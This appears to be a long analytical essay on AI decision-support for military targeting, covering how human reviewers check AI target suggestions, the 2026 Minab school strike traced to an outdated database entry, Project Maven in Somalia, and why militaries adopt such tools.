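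The published results are ratings of the plans that machines and people produced. They don't show how many of the bad AI plans the crews caught, so they don't measure how well people check a machine's plan. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen was sceptical at the start of the third trial but came to trust the tools more after finding that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. That seems a healthy kind of trust, because someone who expects a draft will look for things to fix. If a tool were right 97 percent of the time, crews would find far less to fix and might stop looking.

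### When errors are rare

People often miss things they seldom see. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in airport baggage screening and radiology. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied it with pictures of white blood cells, some of them cancerous. In one laboratory experiment, students missed 51 percent of the cancerous cells when these made up a tenth of the pictures. They missed a smaller share in an otherwise identical task where half the cells were cancerous.

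When the researchers took the majority verdict of seven students, the group missed even more of the rare cancerous cells than the average individual did. Majority voting improves accuracy only if each person is more likely to be right than wrong. If three reviewers each have a 60 percent chance of missing an error, and they judge independently, a majority vote will miss it 65 percent of the time. If any one of them could stop a strike, the error would get through only when all three missed it, which would happen 22 percent of the time. But that advantage shrinks if they tend to miss the same errors, and under this rule one mistaken objection can stop a strike on a real target.

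On a target list that is 90 percent correct, wrong suggestions are as rare as the cancerous cells were in that experiment. If reviewers did no better than the students, they would pass about 50 of the 100 wrong targets on a list of 1,000. That number is only an illustration, because the students classified cells without any suggestions to check.

The prevalence effect also reduces the benefit of better software. In a later experiment by the same researchers, people missed 35 to 40 percent of cancerous cells when these made up a fifth of the pictures. Suppose reviewers of target suggestions behave the same way, and better software raises the share of correct suggestions in a list of 1,000 from 80 to 90 percent. The better software still saves lives in this example, but while errors halve from 200 to 100, the number that reviewers miss falls only from about 75 to 51.

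Lowering the cutoff score raises the share of suggestions that are wrong, which may make reviewers more alert to mistakes. This could offset part of the harm from having less time for each suggestion. But it is a poor reason to lower the cutoff, because reviewers would have to catch a much larger share of the mistakes just to keep the number of wrong approvals from rising.

The later experiment took place on DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants had no time limit, yet they missed more than a third of the rare cells in the conditions that kept the true proportion of those cells. Giving reviewers more time may therefore not help much if they have stopped expecting to find anything.

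Epping and colleagues then changed the feedback participants received. The app mixed in test pictures with known answers and told participants how they had done on those. When cancerous cells made up half of the test pictures instead of a fifth, participants missed fewer cancerous cells among the other pictures as well, but they also wrongly flagged more healthy cells. The result supports planting known errors in a target list, if commanders accept that reviewers will reject more real targets.

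Some participants gave the probability that a cell was cancerous instead of answering yes or no. When few of the test pictures showed cancer, groups of nine who gave probabilities missed fewer cancerous cells than groups who voted. A yes-or-no answer doesn't record how unsure a person is, and neither does an approval button on a target screen. After the researchers statistically corrected for each person's bias and then for the group's, the groups missed only about 9 percent of cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 3 percent of healthy ones. This correction required test pictures with known answers, and a targeting staff may not learn the truth about enough past targets to do the same.

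People find it even harder to stay alert when a machine is nearly always right. In a review that Kahn and colleagues quote, Lyell and Coiera (2016) found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A few early mistakes may not be enough to keep people on guard. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected AI labels on tables of emissions data, and the accuracy of the labels on the first three screens did not affect how they handled the next seven. The experiment used only ten screens, so it can't show what happens after weeks of reliable service.

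### An AI that suggests too much

In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) tested how an AI's cutoff score affects the work of 78 professional annotators, who marked every face in a set of videos so that software could blur the faces. One group worked without AI. Another received suggestions from a "restrained" AI, which kept only detections scored at least 0.8 out of 1. The third used a "zealous" AI with a cutoff of 0.01, although a filter removed duplicates and very brief detections before anyone saw them.

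The table gives the average time for each 30-second video and an accuracy score, F1, that combines precision with the share of real faces found.

| Group | Hours per video | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy after human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.05 | n/a | 94.5% |
| Restrained AI | 0.91 | 93.4% | 96.9% |
| Zealous AI | 0.73 | 90.9% | 96.8% |

The zealous AI suggested more faces, and more of its suggestions were wrong. It had the lower accuracy score, but people finished faster with it and found more of the faces. The extra suggestions saved work because an annotator could delete a false face with two clicks, whereas adding a missing one could mean drawing and adjusting boxes across many frames.

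People may die if a reviewer fails to remove a false target, whereas an annotator who fails to remove a false face causes the software to blur a patch of wall. The effort also differs, because rejecting a false target can take more work than approving it. The experiment is good evidence that a low cutoff can help in some jobs, but it does not support using one for strikes.

In the pilot studies, annotators spent most of their effort on a small fraction of bad suggestions, so an average review time would have been a poor guide to the hard cases. The researchers also tried labelling each suggestion "certain" or "uncertain", but dropped the idea because it confused people and made the task more complex. A confidence score on a target suggestion might cause similar problems unless reviewers know how to use it.

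Xu and colleagues later took the AI away. Annotators who had worked with the restrained AI were slower on difficult videos than those who had never had AI, and the less experienced workers accounted for most of the difference. Some novices who had worked with the zealous AI missed more faces. These effects appeared after only two or three weeks with the software. They give some support to Patricia Brennan's view that analysts need practice in developing targets to question a machine's recommendation.

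The annotators earned an hourly wage and had no reason to hurry. Xu and colleagues also excluded any video that someone finished in under six minutes, the minimum time needed to check every frame. That was reasonable in a study of careful work, but it removed the kind of rushed approval that Israeli officers described. Nobody can infer from the results how annotators would have behaved with a long queue and a superior demanding more.

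### What volume does by itself

None of these experiments varied the number of target suggestions per reviewer. Xu and colleagues came closest, but their two AIs differed in precision as well as in the number of suggestions, and they suggested faces rather than targets. How the length of a list affects the quality of target review therefore still has to be inferred from studies of separate parts of the problem.

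These studies do little to isolate the effect of time pressure. The aircraft study had limits of 10 and 7 seconds, but it also hid parts of the aircraft to make some rounds harder. A difference between easy and hard rounds could therefore come from the missing information rather than the shorter time limit. The blood-cell study shows that people can miss rare errors without any time pressure, but it doesn't measure how many more they would miss with it.

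Long watches are a separate problem, which psychologists have studied since the Second World War. In experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a clock-like pointer for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. A target reviewer has a more varied job and can take breaks, so the decline might be slower. But the reviewer's shift may last 12 hours, and a wrong suggestion has no visible signal like the pointer's jump to mark it.

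An armed force could measure the effect of volume directly by giving trained reviewers the same planted errors in lists of 20 and 200 suggestions over shifts of equal length. In a second version, it could add reviewers in proportion to the list's length, so that the time per suggestion stayed the same. If reviewers then caught the same share of errors on both lists, adding staff would be enough to maintain the quality of review. If they caught fewer on the longer list, the cause would be something else about large operations, such as the difficulty of coordinating a bigger team.

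### When people overrule the machine

Reviewers sometimes reject correct machine suggestions. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. The case suggests that human control does not always protect civilians. A targeting system could save lives by warning operators that a building is protected, but only if they act on the warning.

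Hospital staff often don't use the decision support available to them. A review of clinical studies described in *Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024) found that practitioners used such systems in only 34 percent of the cases where they could have. They may have distrusted the systems, but they may also have been busy or already sure of the answer. Doctors can often choose whether to consult the software, whereas people reviewing targets start with a suggestion already in front of them.

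Reviewers seem to do better when they are somewhat sceptical of AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, people with less favourable attitudes to AI corrected more of its errors and were more accurate overall than people who liked it. More than half of the annotators had not answered the attitude survey, and they performed much like those who liked AI. This result alone does not justify recruiting sceptics into an armed force's review teams, because people who dislike AI may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they work. But it suggests that reviewers can be wary of software without rejecting everything it produces.

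The effect of experience is harder to assess. Meyer reports a fairly consistent finding that a person with a decision aid does no better than whichever of the two is better alone, and that experts gain little from the aid. In Xu and colleagues' study, however, annotators working with AI did better than both the AI and unaided annotators. The task may explain the difference. Anyone can recognise a face, so the annotators could see and correct most of the software's mistakes, but a person who is worse at a task than the machine may replace right answers with wrong ones. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also describes the research as mixed and cites cases in which operators caught errors by automated systems.

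The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions by experienced staff. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-welfare service whose software showed call workers some miscalculated risk scores. The workers' decisions about which cases to pursue matched the correct scores better than the wrong ones on their screens. They pursued around 30 percent of the cases with the lowest displayed scores and declined some marked as high-risk.

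These workers were making serious decisions in their normal jobs, not taking a short test. They could catch the errors because they had other information about each case. Experienced target analysts might do as well, but probably only if they too have evidence that did not come from the software.

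## The Minab school strike and checks that rely on old data

Evidence of that kind existed for a primary school in Minab, a city in south-eastern Iran, but apparently never reached the people who approved the building as a target. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US investigators provisionally concluded that American forces had struck it by mistake, using outdated information. The Pentagon had not published its findings by mid-July, so the public account relies largely on anonymous officials and satellite pictures.

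### From naval base to school

Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school building and a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard in one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Washington Post found that by early 2016 a wall separated them and the school had its own entrance, and that by 2017 an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth. Air Force Times reports that the school was less than 100 yards from the base, had a website and was active on social media.

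The building's entry in the US target database did not change. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs this database, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering updates by hand. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an automated replacement is years behind schedule. A person familiar with the process told the Post that either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for keeping the Minab entry current. If insiders are unsure whose job it was, each office may have assumed that the other was doing it.

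Accounts of the entry differ. The Decoder describes it as a naval facility, while one of the Post's sources said the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another source knew that an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but could not tell whether the missile had hit the wrong building or staff had mistaken the school for the depot. Later reports suggest the cause was an outdated entry rather than a stray missile.

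### A correction in the wrong system

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the people who developed targets never saw the note. A US official similarly said in Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

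The New York Times reportedly found that the pictures used for the strike were seven years old. That would date them to about 2019, when the wall had been standing for at least three years and the play area for about two, so the age of the pictures can't be the whole explanation. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests another explanation, that the changes were subtle and reviewers who did not compare newer pictures with older ones had little reason to doubt that the area was military. They would have seen a walled building beside a naval base, with a label that fitted.

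### Warnings, approval and attack

The Pentagon's target-development software showed users warnings that intelligence on some potential targets was badly out of date and needed checking again. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. If this is right, the commanders could have seen a problem without knowing about the school, because the software had marked which intelligence was old.

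Central Command officers produced the coordinates from the DIA's outdated data, according to a New York Times report cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Legal advisers normally review such a target before a three-star commander approves it, but in March it was still unclear who had approved this one. Military experts told Albergotti that staff would have removed the building from the list if anyone had identified it as a school.

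Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the command asked the intelligence agencies to vet them. Vetting is optional, although one former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. If nothing in the Minab folder pointed to a school, the warning about the age of the data was probably the best reason anyone had to request vetting.

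Reviewers usually look over the targets again in the last day or two before a strike, which would have been another chance to catch the error. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for that comparison before the Minab strike.

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, a Saturday and a school day in Iran. Teachers in Minab phoned parents and asked them to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools would close. The provincial governor said the strike happened at around 10:45, but a father who survived it told the Post that he had arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting outside for his two sons when the first missile hit. Munitions struck at least five buildings in the compound.

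### The death toll and the inquiry

Airwars spent months checking names and identified 157 of the dead: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 members of staff and five parents. It puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian officials say more than 175 people died, and Cohen cites state media for a figure of 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in all. Even if the total were 168 and the 11 people not yet identified were all children, the number of children would be 134. Some reports may have mistaken an early total of 168 deaths for the number of children.

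Analysts took only a week to complete the first two stages of the battle damage assessment, which indicated that the US was responsible. In March the Pentagon assigned a fuller investigation to an officer from outside Central Command, who reportedly submitted a report in April. *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) quotes Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that on 13 July more than two dozen senators demanded the findings within a week, and that a Pentagon official replied that the investigation was ongoing. President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American, but in July he acknowledged that old intelligence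 or a mistake by US forces might have been the cause.

By early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts usually review all the relevant images and other intelligence. A US official told CNN the independent investigation was meant to replace it. Cohen's sources suspected a political motive, because a DIA assessment the year before had contradicted Trump's account of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. They also said Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned in interviews, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

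### Why a longer review would not have helped

A same-source check compares a suggestion with the data that produced it, while an independent check uses evidence gathered separately. In the Minab case, reviewers could have spent a whole day comparing the target folder with the database without finding the error, because the folder's description came from that database.

The difference shows up in how confident a reviewer should be after a target passes. If e is the share of entries that are wrong and m is the chance that a check misses an error, and the check never raises a false alarm, then:

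chance that an entry is wrong after it passes = (e × m) ÷ (e × m + 1 − e)

Suppose one in ten entries of a certain age is wrong. A same-source check misses every such error, so m is 1 and the chance of an error stays at 10 percent. Suppose instead that the reviewer gets a new satellite picture that would reveal eight out of ten changes of use, so m is 0.2. If the picture shows nothing unusual, the chance of an error falls to about 2 percent. The reviewer may feel equally reassured by either check.

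Extra review time can't make up for outdated data. In the hypothetical headquarters with 1,000 suggestions and 50 errors, a 30-minute check caught 80 percent of the errors, assuming reviewers could find all of them in the file. Suppose instead that 20 of the 50 come from outdated database entries and can't be found in the file. The same check then catches 24 of the other 30, so 26 wrong targets get through. Doubling the time to an hour reduces that to about 21, and no amount of time brings it below 20. If a five-minute look at a recent picture exposed half of the outdated entries, adding it to the 30-minute check would reduce the 26 to 16.

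Checks against the same source still catch mistakes that people make after the data leave the database, such as a mistyped coordinate or a folder attached to the wrong building. They become dangerous when staff treat them as confirmation that the database is right.

The number of people or programs that check a target is a poor measure of how independent the checks are. An analyst, a lawyer and a commander who read the same folder can make different judgements about the law and military value, but they have only one source for what the building is. Software that combines many feeds can have the same problem. In 2024 Central Command had connected the Maven Smart System to 179 data sources, and if several of them copied a building's function from the DIA database, their agreement would not be additional evidence that the function was correct.

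The school's website was an independent source because the school had published it without reference to American records. The analyst's 2019 note would also have helped if it had reached the target database, but it could not have protected the health clinic that the strikes also hit. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reports that a wall separated the clinic from the base only around 2024, and that the clinic opened in 2025. The Post dates the walls to 2022. Either way, the walls were newer than the note and the seven-year-old pictures, so only a new check of the site could have revealed the clinic.

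Software could provide some of these fresh looks. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since it can quickly compare many satellite images and search public information. Some targeting experts also hope that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps would flag suspicious entries for human review. This seems a good use of AI, provided the program searches outside the target database. A language model that only summarised the Minab folder would have repeated the mistake. Someone must also act on the flags, and commanders had reportedly already bypassed one set of warnings.

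### Human error, tempo or staff cuts

Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they considered a common human one. They are probably right about the origin of the mistake. The compound had been in the database for well over ten years, since before Project Maven began. It was also a fixed site in a country the US had long planned to fight, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. A former senior defence official told the Post that he would be surprised if the building had not already been on a target list.

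But an old human error can still reach a commander as an AI suggestion. The Post's sources said that Maven suggested targets while the US was planning the war. It may have suggested the school because of the old entry, or planners may have taken the building from an existing list. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target. If so, both sides of the argument are partly right, because the software passed on an error that people had made.

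Other sources put more weight on the pace of the campaign. Three people who know the vetting process told the Post that the campaign's speed and scale may have meant older targets were not vetted again. Another said that the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts at Central Command. The reported reason for bypassing the warnings, "expediency", also fits this explanation.

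The pace of the campaign can't explain why the entry stayed wrong for a decade, though, and the US chose when to attack. Checking each of the first day's 1,000 or so targets for ten minutes would have taken about 167 hours, or 14 people working one 12-hour shift. Re-verifying an entry could take much longer, but even at five hours per target, 100 people working the same shifts could have finished in a little over four days. The military may have lacked qualified people or had reasons not to wait, but those would be decisions about staff and timing that the speed of the software would not have forced.

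Staff cuts are the third possible explanation. Congress had the Pentagon create the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in late 2022. Civilian-harm teams helped commanders confirm that targets were military, helped compile no-strike lists and suggested smaller weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the programme back soon after he took office in 2025. Central Command's own team shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). Wes Bryant, who had worked at the centre, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its updates to the no-strike lists.

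The cuts removed people who might have caught the error, but they did not create it. The centre had existed for more than two years before Hegseth arrived, and the entry went uncorrected throughout that time. Bryant said the no-strike list was known to be out of date when he worked there. Jack Shanahan, the general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs. He also said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

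These explanations can all be true, since one concerns where the error came from and the others concern why nobody caught it. The Pentagon's own records could show how much each contributed:

- The date on which the building joined the strike list, and who or what nominated it, would show whether Maven had a part. An old list that planners copied by hand would rule out an AI suggestion, whereas a Maven recommendation from the final weeks would not.
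- The log of bypassed warnings would help to test the tempo explanation. If commanders had routinely dismissed such warnings in quiet years, haste was not the main reason. If they had usually ordered new checks until early 2026, it probably was.
- Files from before the cuts would show whether civilian-harm staff had ever examined the Minab compound. Corrections at similar sites would suggest that a full team might have saved the school. If the team had looked at Minab and missed it, or had never worked on entries of this kind, the cuts would matter less.

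A wider audit would be even more useful, because one terrible case can't show whether the database was wrong about one target in 1,000 or one in 20. The military could take a random sample of first-day targets, have people check them against current pictures, and count the wrong entries.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Casualty records from a whole campaign might show more about the effect of AI than a single strike does. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars that The Intercept also published, examined US strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the analysis's figures for the two years before and after. The deaths per strike are calculated from those figures.

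| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate for the other 19. The higher rate is weak evidence in itself, because roughly nine strikes before Maven and just over 30 afterwards had reported civilian casualties, and with numbers that small the difference in rates could be due to chance.

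In 2017, President Trump also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where commanders no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more deaths without AI.

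The timing supports this. According to Amnesty International figures reported by SpaceWar, strikes surged in April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived. US forces carried out 34 strikes in the rest of 2017 and 47 in 2018, Maven's first full year, or just under four a month in both periods. The pace jumped in early 2019, with 24 strikes in two months. Amnesty and Airwars may count strikes differently, but a comparison that starts in December 2017 puts the first months of the surge in the "before" period, which makes it harder to see when the surge began.

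Part of the change in the casualty figures could reflect who was collecting reports, because the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, as Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains. Airwars also estimated there that declared or likely US actions had killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007. The new analysis has a minimum of 104 for four years alone, so it must include more doubtful strikes or use revised data. In early 2020 the US military acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2020).

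Dividing deaths by strikes does not isolate Maven's effect either. One of the programme's aims was to find more targets. If it succeeded, some of the additional strikes happened because of Maven, and the deaths they caused are among its effects even if each strike was no more dangerous than before. To measure Maven's effect, researchers would need to compare strikes that used it with others from the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets, but the information needed for that comparison is classified.

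One strike in Syria does have a known link to Maven. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was about who was in it. A recent image might have saved the school in Minab, but in this case it could not show that the men were farm workers.

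Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm in Somalia or made targeting more accurate. The records don't show that it increased harm either. Showing that the software protects civilians, or that it increases harm, would require the same classified data.

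## Why militaries deploy these systems

Armed forces adopted this software without published evidence that it spares civilians, and most of the reasons their officials give concern speed or staffing. Only some of these reasons require long lists of target suggestions. For the others, a few quick or accurate suggestions would be enough.

### More data than people can watch

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that when Project Maven began in 2017, analysts typically spent 16-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies that might signal a threat. Even with those hours, nobody reviewed any of the footage from some drones that filmed around the clock in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to CSIS.

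Analysts need a good filter to reduce how much they have to look at, because a crude one can add to the overload. According to a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, Hamas operatives often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and Israeli software could not tell their conversations from ones about fruit, so it flagged both. "Do I really want to hear about every watermelon in Gaza?" asked a person familiar with the work.

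A related motive is needing fewer staff. Stanley told Congress that in Iraq and Afghanistan "scaling operations meant scaling people". Yossi Sariel, who commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit from 2021, predicted in a book that within five years AI could replace 80 percent of the analysts who specialise in foreign languages. Under his command the unit cut Arabic specialists, and by October 2023 engineers and other technical staff made up 60 percent of its employees, twice the share of a decade earlier.

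A force that only wants to save staff needs the same number of suggestions from fewer people, but it risks losing the people who would notice the software's mistakes. An internal audit found that some of the unit's Arabic-language tools misinterpreted key slang, the sort of error an Arabic specialist would catch.

Early in the 2023 war, though, about 300 soldiers worked around the clock at Israel's target centre, and vetting a suggestion took between three minutes and five hours. If each soldier worked 12 hours a day, they supplied 3,600 hours of work, or more than eight hours for each of the 429 targets the army attacked on an average day. Many of the soldiers had other tasks, and they also vetted suggestions that never led to a strike, so the real review time was presumably much shorter. Even so, the figures are further evidence that a shortage of staff does not explain the 20-second checks.

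### Lists that ran out

Israel wanted large numbers of targets because, as RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI* explains, its air force had hit every target it knew of within a few weeks in earlier wars. In 2019 the government announced a targeting directorate to build up a stock in advance. Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* quotes Sariel's ambition to have 80,000 targets ready before a war and to add 1,500 every day during it. That daily figure is three and a half times the number of targets Israel attacked per day in Gaza in the first 35 days of the 2023 war.

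In that war the army again ran low on targets. Two people familiar with the operation told the Post that the army used the Gospel to quickly add hundreds more, which let the campaign continue without interruption.

Whether more suggestions help a military depends on why its target list ran out. If the enemy has hidden its launchers well, software that finds them solves a military problem. If the air force has already destroyed most of what was worth destroying, the new targets will mostly be less important, and the case for killing bystanders to hit them is weaker.

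A large stock of targets also needs upkeep. Under Israel's older procedure, analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources and keep the information current. If rechecking one entry took an hour, rechecking 80,000 once a year would occupy about 45 people full time. A force that builds the stock without paying for those people will accumulate outdated entries, like the one for the school in Minab.

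### Striking before the enemy moves or recovers

According to Klare, American officers value Maven's speed because it lets them hit Iranian forces repeatedly before they can rebuild. A crew trying to hit a launcher before it drives away needs one quick, correct suggestion, and a thousand others in the same queue would only get in the way. Keeping an enemy from recovering requires rechecking sites already struck, so it depends more on damage assessment than on new targets.

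A surprise attack on a whole military requires a long list of targets. In The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*, Craig Jones of Newcastle University says that AI's scale and speed allow the Pentagon to kill leaders while removing the regime's ability to respond. But because the attacker chooses the date, it can spend the preceding weeks checking the targets.

Some of the most useful gains in speed don't involve target suggestions. The Washington Institute reports that the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting threat warnings to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. If such a warning is wrong, the crew usually makes an unnecessary detour, whereas a wrong target suggestion can kill people.

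### Fear of a faster rival

The Department of War (2026), as the US government now calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy on 9 January that is based on the idea of a race. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend. The memo does not estimate either risk.

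Stanley named China as the rival, telling Congress that the Chinese state had put $150 billion to $300 billion into the energy and computing infrastructure behind AI in recent decades, compared with tens of billions in coordinated US federal investment. The comparison leaves out private money, and by Stanley's own account American companies spent more than $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Computing capacity is also a poor measure of how fast an army can choose targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists China among the countries experimenting with decision support systems, which makes the American worry reasonable but does not show that China is ahead.

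This fear is the best argument for both speed and volume. In a war over Taiwan, for instance, US forces might face hundreds of ships and mobile launchers within days. Many would be warships at sea or vehicles in the open, which a reviewer can check against a picture far more easily than a name that software has scored from phone records. The argument is much weaker for a list of 37,000 suspected militants in a territory that one side already watches day and night.

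### The claim that better information spares civilians

The Israeli army told the Post that its AI tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". Outsiders can't test this claim, partly because the army raised its limits on civilian deaths at the start of the war in which it relied heavily on AI. Stanley argues more cautiously in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that people and machines both make mistakes and will make fewer if each checks the other. That could work where the person has evidence that the machine lacks.

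Blaise Misztal, whose institute promotes military cooperation with Israel, argues that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, the shorter a war will be and the fewer people will die. When the Post published his remark, the war in Gaza had lasted 14 months. It might have lasted longer without AI, but it is a poor example for his argument that speed shortens wars.

RUSI concluded in 2024 that Israel had used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than refine it. A military that mainly wanted to protect civilians would ask for accuracy, and often for shorter lists. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". One such feature would be a program that searches for school websites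 near every proposed target, which would probably be cheap compared with the rest of Maven. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and he warns that AI that simply copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error.

### Strike counts as proof of success

Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran. "The question now is not whether it works," he added, but how to extend it to more than three million users. The number of strikes shows that the system can handle a large campaign, but not how many of the targets were the right ones or whether hitting them mattered.

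Other officials use counts in the same way. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the opening of the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 attack on Iraq, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Stanley also cited a strike count to help block a lawsuit over alleged illegal pollution of Black neighbourhoods, brought by opponents of data facilities run by xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. Stanley stated in an affidavit that Grok's uninterrupted operation was a matter of national security and that Grok had helped deliver 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*.

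People can count strikes the same day, but they may need months to establish that mistakes were made. Strike counts are also one of the few incentives that favour volume for its own sake.

### Directives, budgets and suppliers

Hegseth's January memo rewards speed in both adopting and using AI. Officials must report every month on how quickly the main projects deploy and how long their operating cycles take. Future funding is to depend mainly on usage and "mission impact". The memo's named measures don't include an error rate, although officials could define mission impact to include one. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI or autonomous systems face a funding review. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not set in law, including those on testing. Suppliers must be able to deliver new models within 30 days of public release.

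During the Iran campaign, use of Maven on classified networks rose by 89 percent from one month to the next. But *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that fewer than half of Pentagon employees use AI, and that the quality of the resulting work remains unclear.

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) supports rapid adoption and says many of the old barriers deserved to go, but it criticizes the Pentagon for not building the capacity to evaluate what it buys. A presidential memorandum of 5 June made assurance, which includes ensuring that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but did not name an office to do the work or direct money to it. In May the Pentagon had raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, with no matching growth in evaluation, staff or legal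 capacity.

Maven now has a more permanent place in the budget. On 9 March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a "program of record", a formally approved purchase with its own budget entry. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system called the Joint Fires Network for the 2027 fiscal year. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract, the most the government may spend under it, passed $1 billion in May 2025.

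Steady funding could pay for testing and training as easily as for new features. It also gives officials and Palantir a reason to show each year that people are using the system. Palantir says the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years. The company gains from more users and tasks on its platform, but a longer target list helps it only if the list makes the product look more valuable. As Stanley said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), the Pentagon is extending Maven to logistics, supply chains and budgets, none of which needs more targets.

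### How a long list creates demand for strikes

When people develop every target by hand, their working hours limit what a commander can consider attacking. Suppose each target takes 40 hours to develop and a team has 200 working hours a day. The team can finish five targets a day and will choose the most important. If software cuts the work to one hour per target, the same team can finish 200, and the additional 195 will mostly be people or buildings that nobody would previously have spent 40 hours on. The commander must then decide whether to attack them, a decision commanders seldom faced before.

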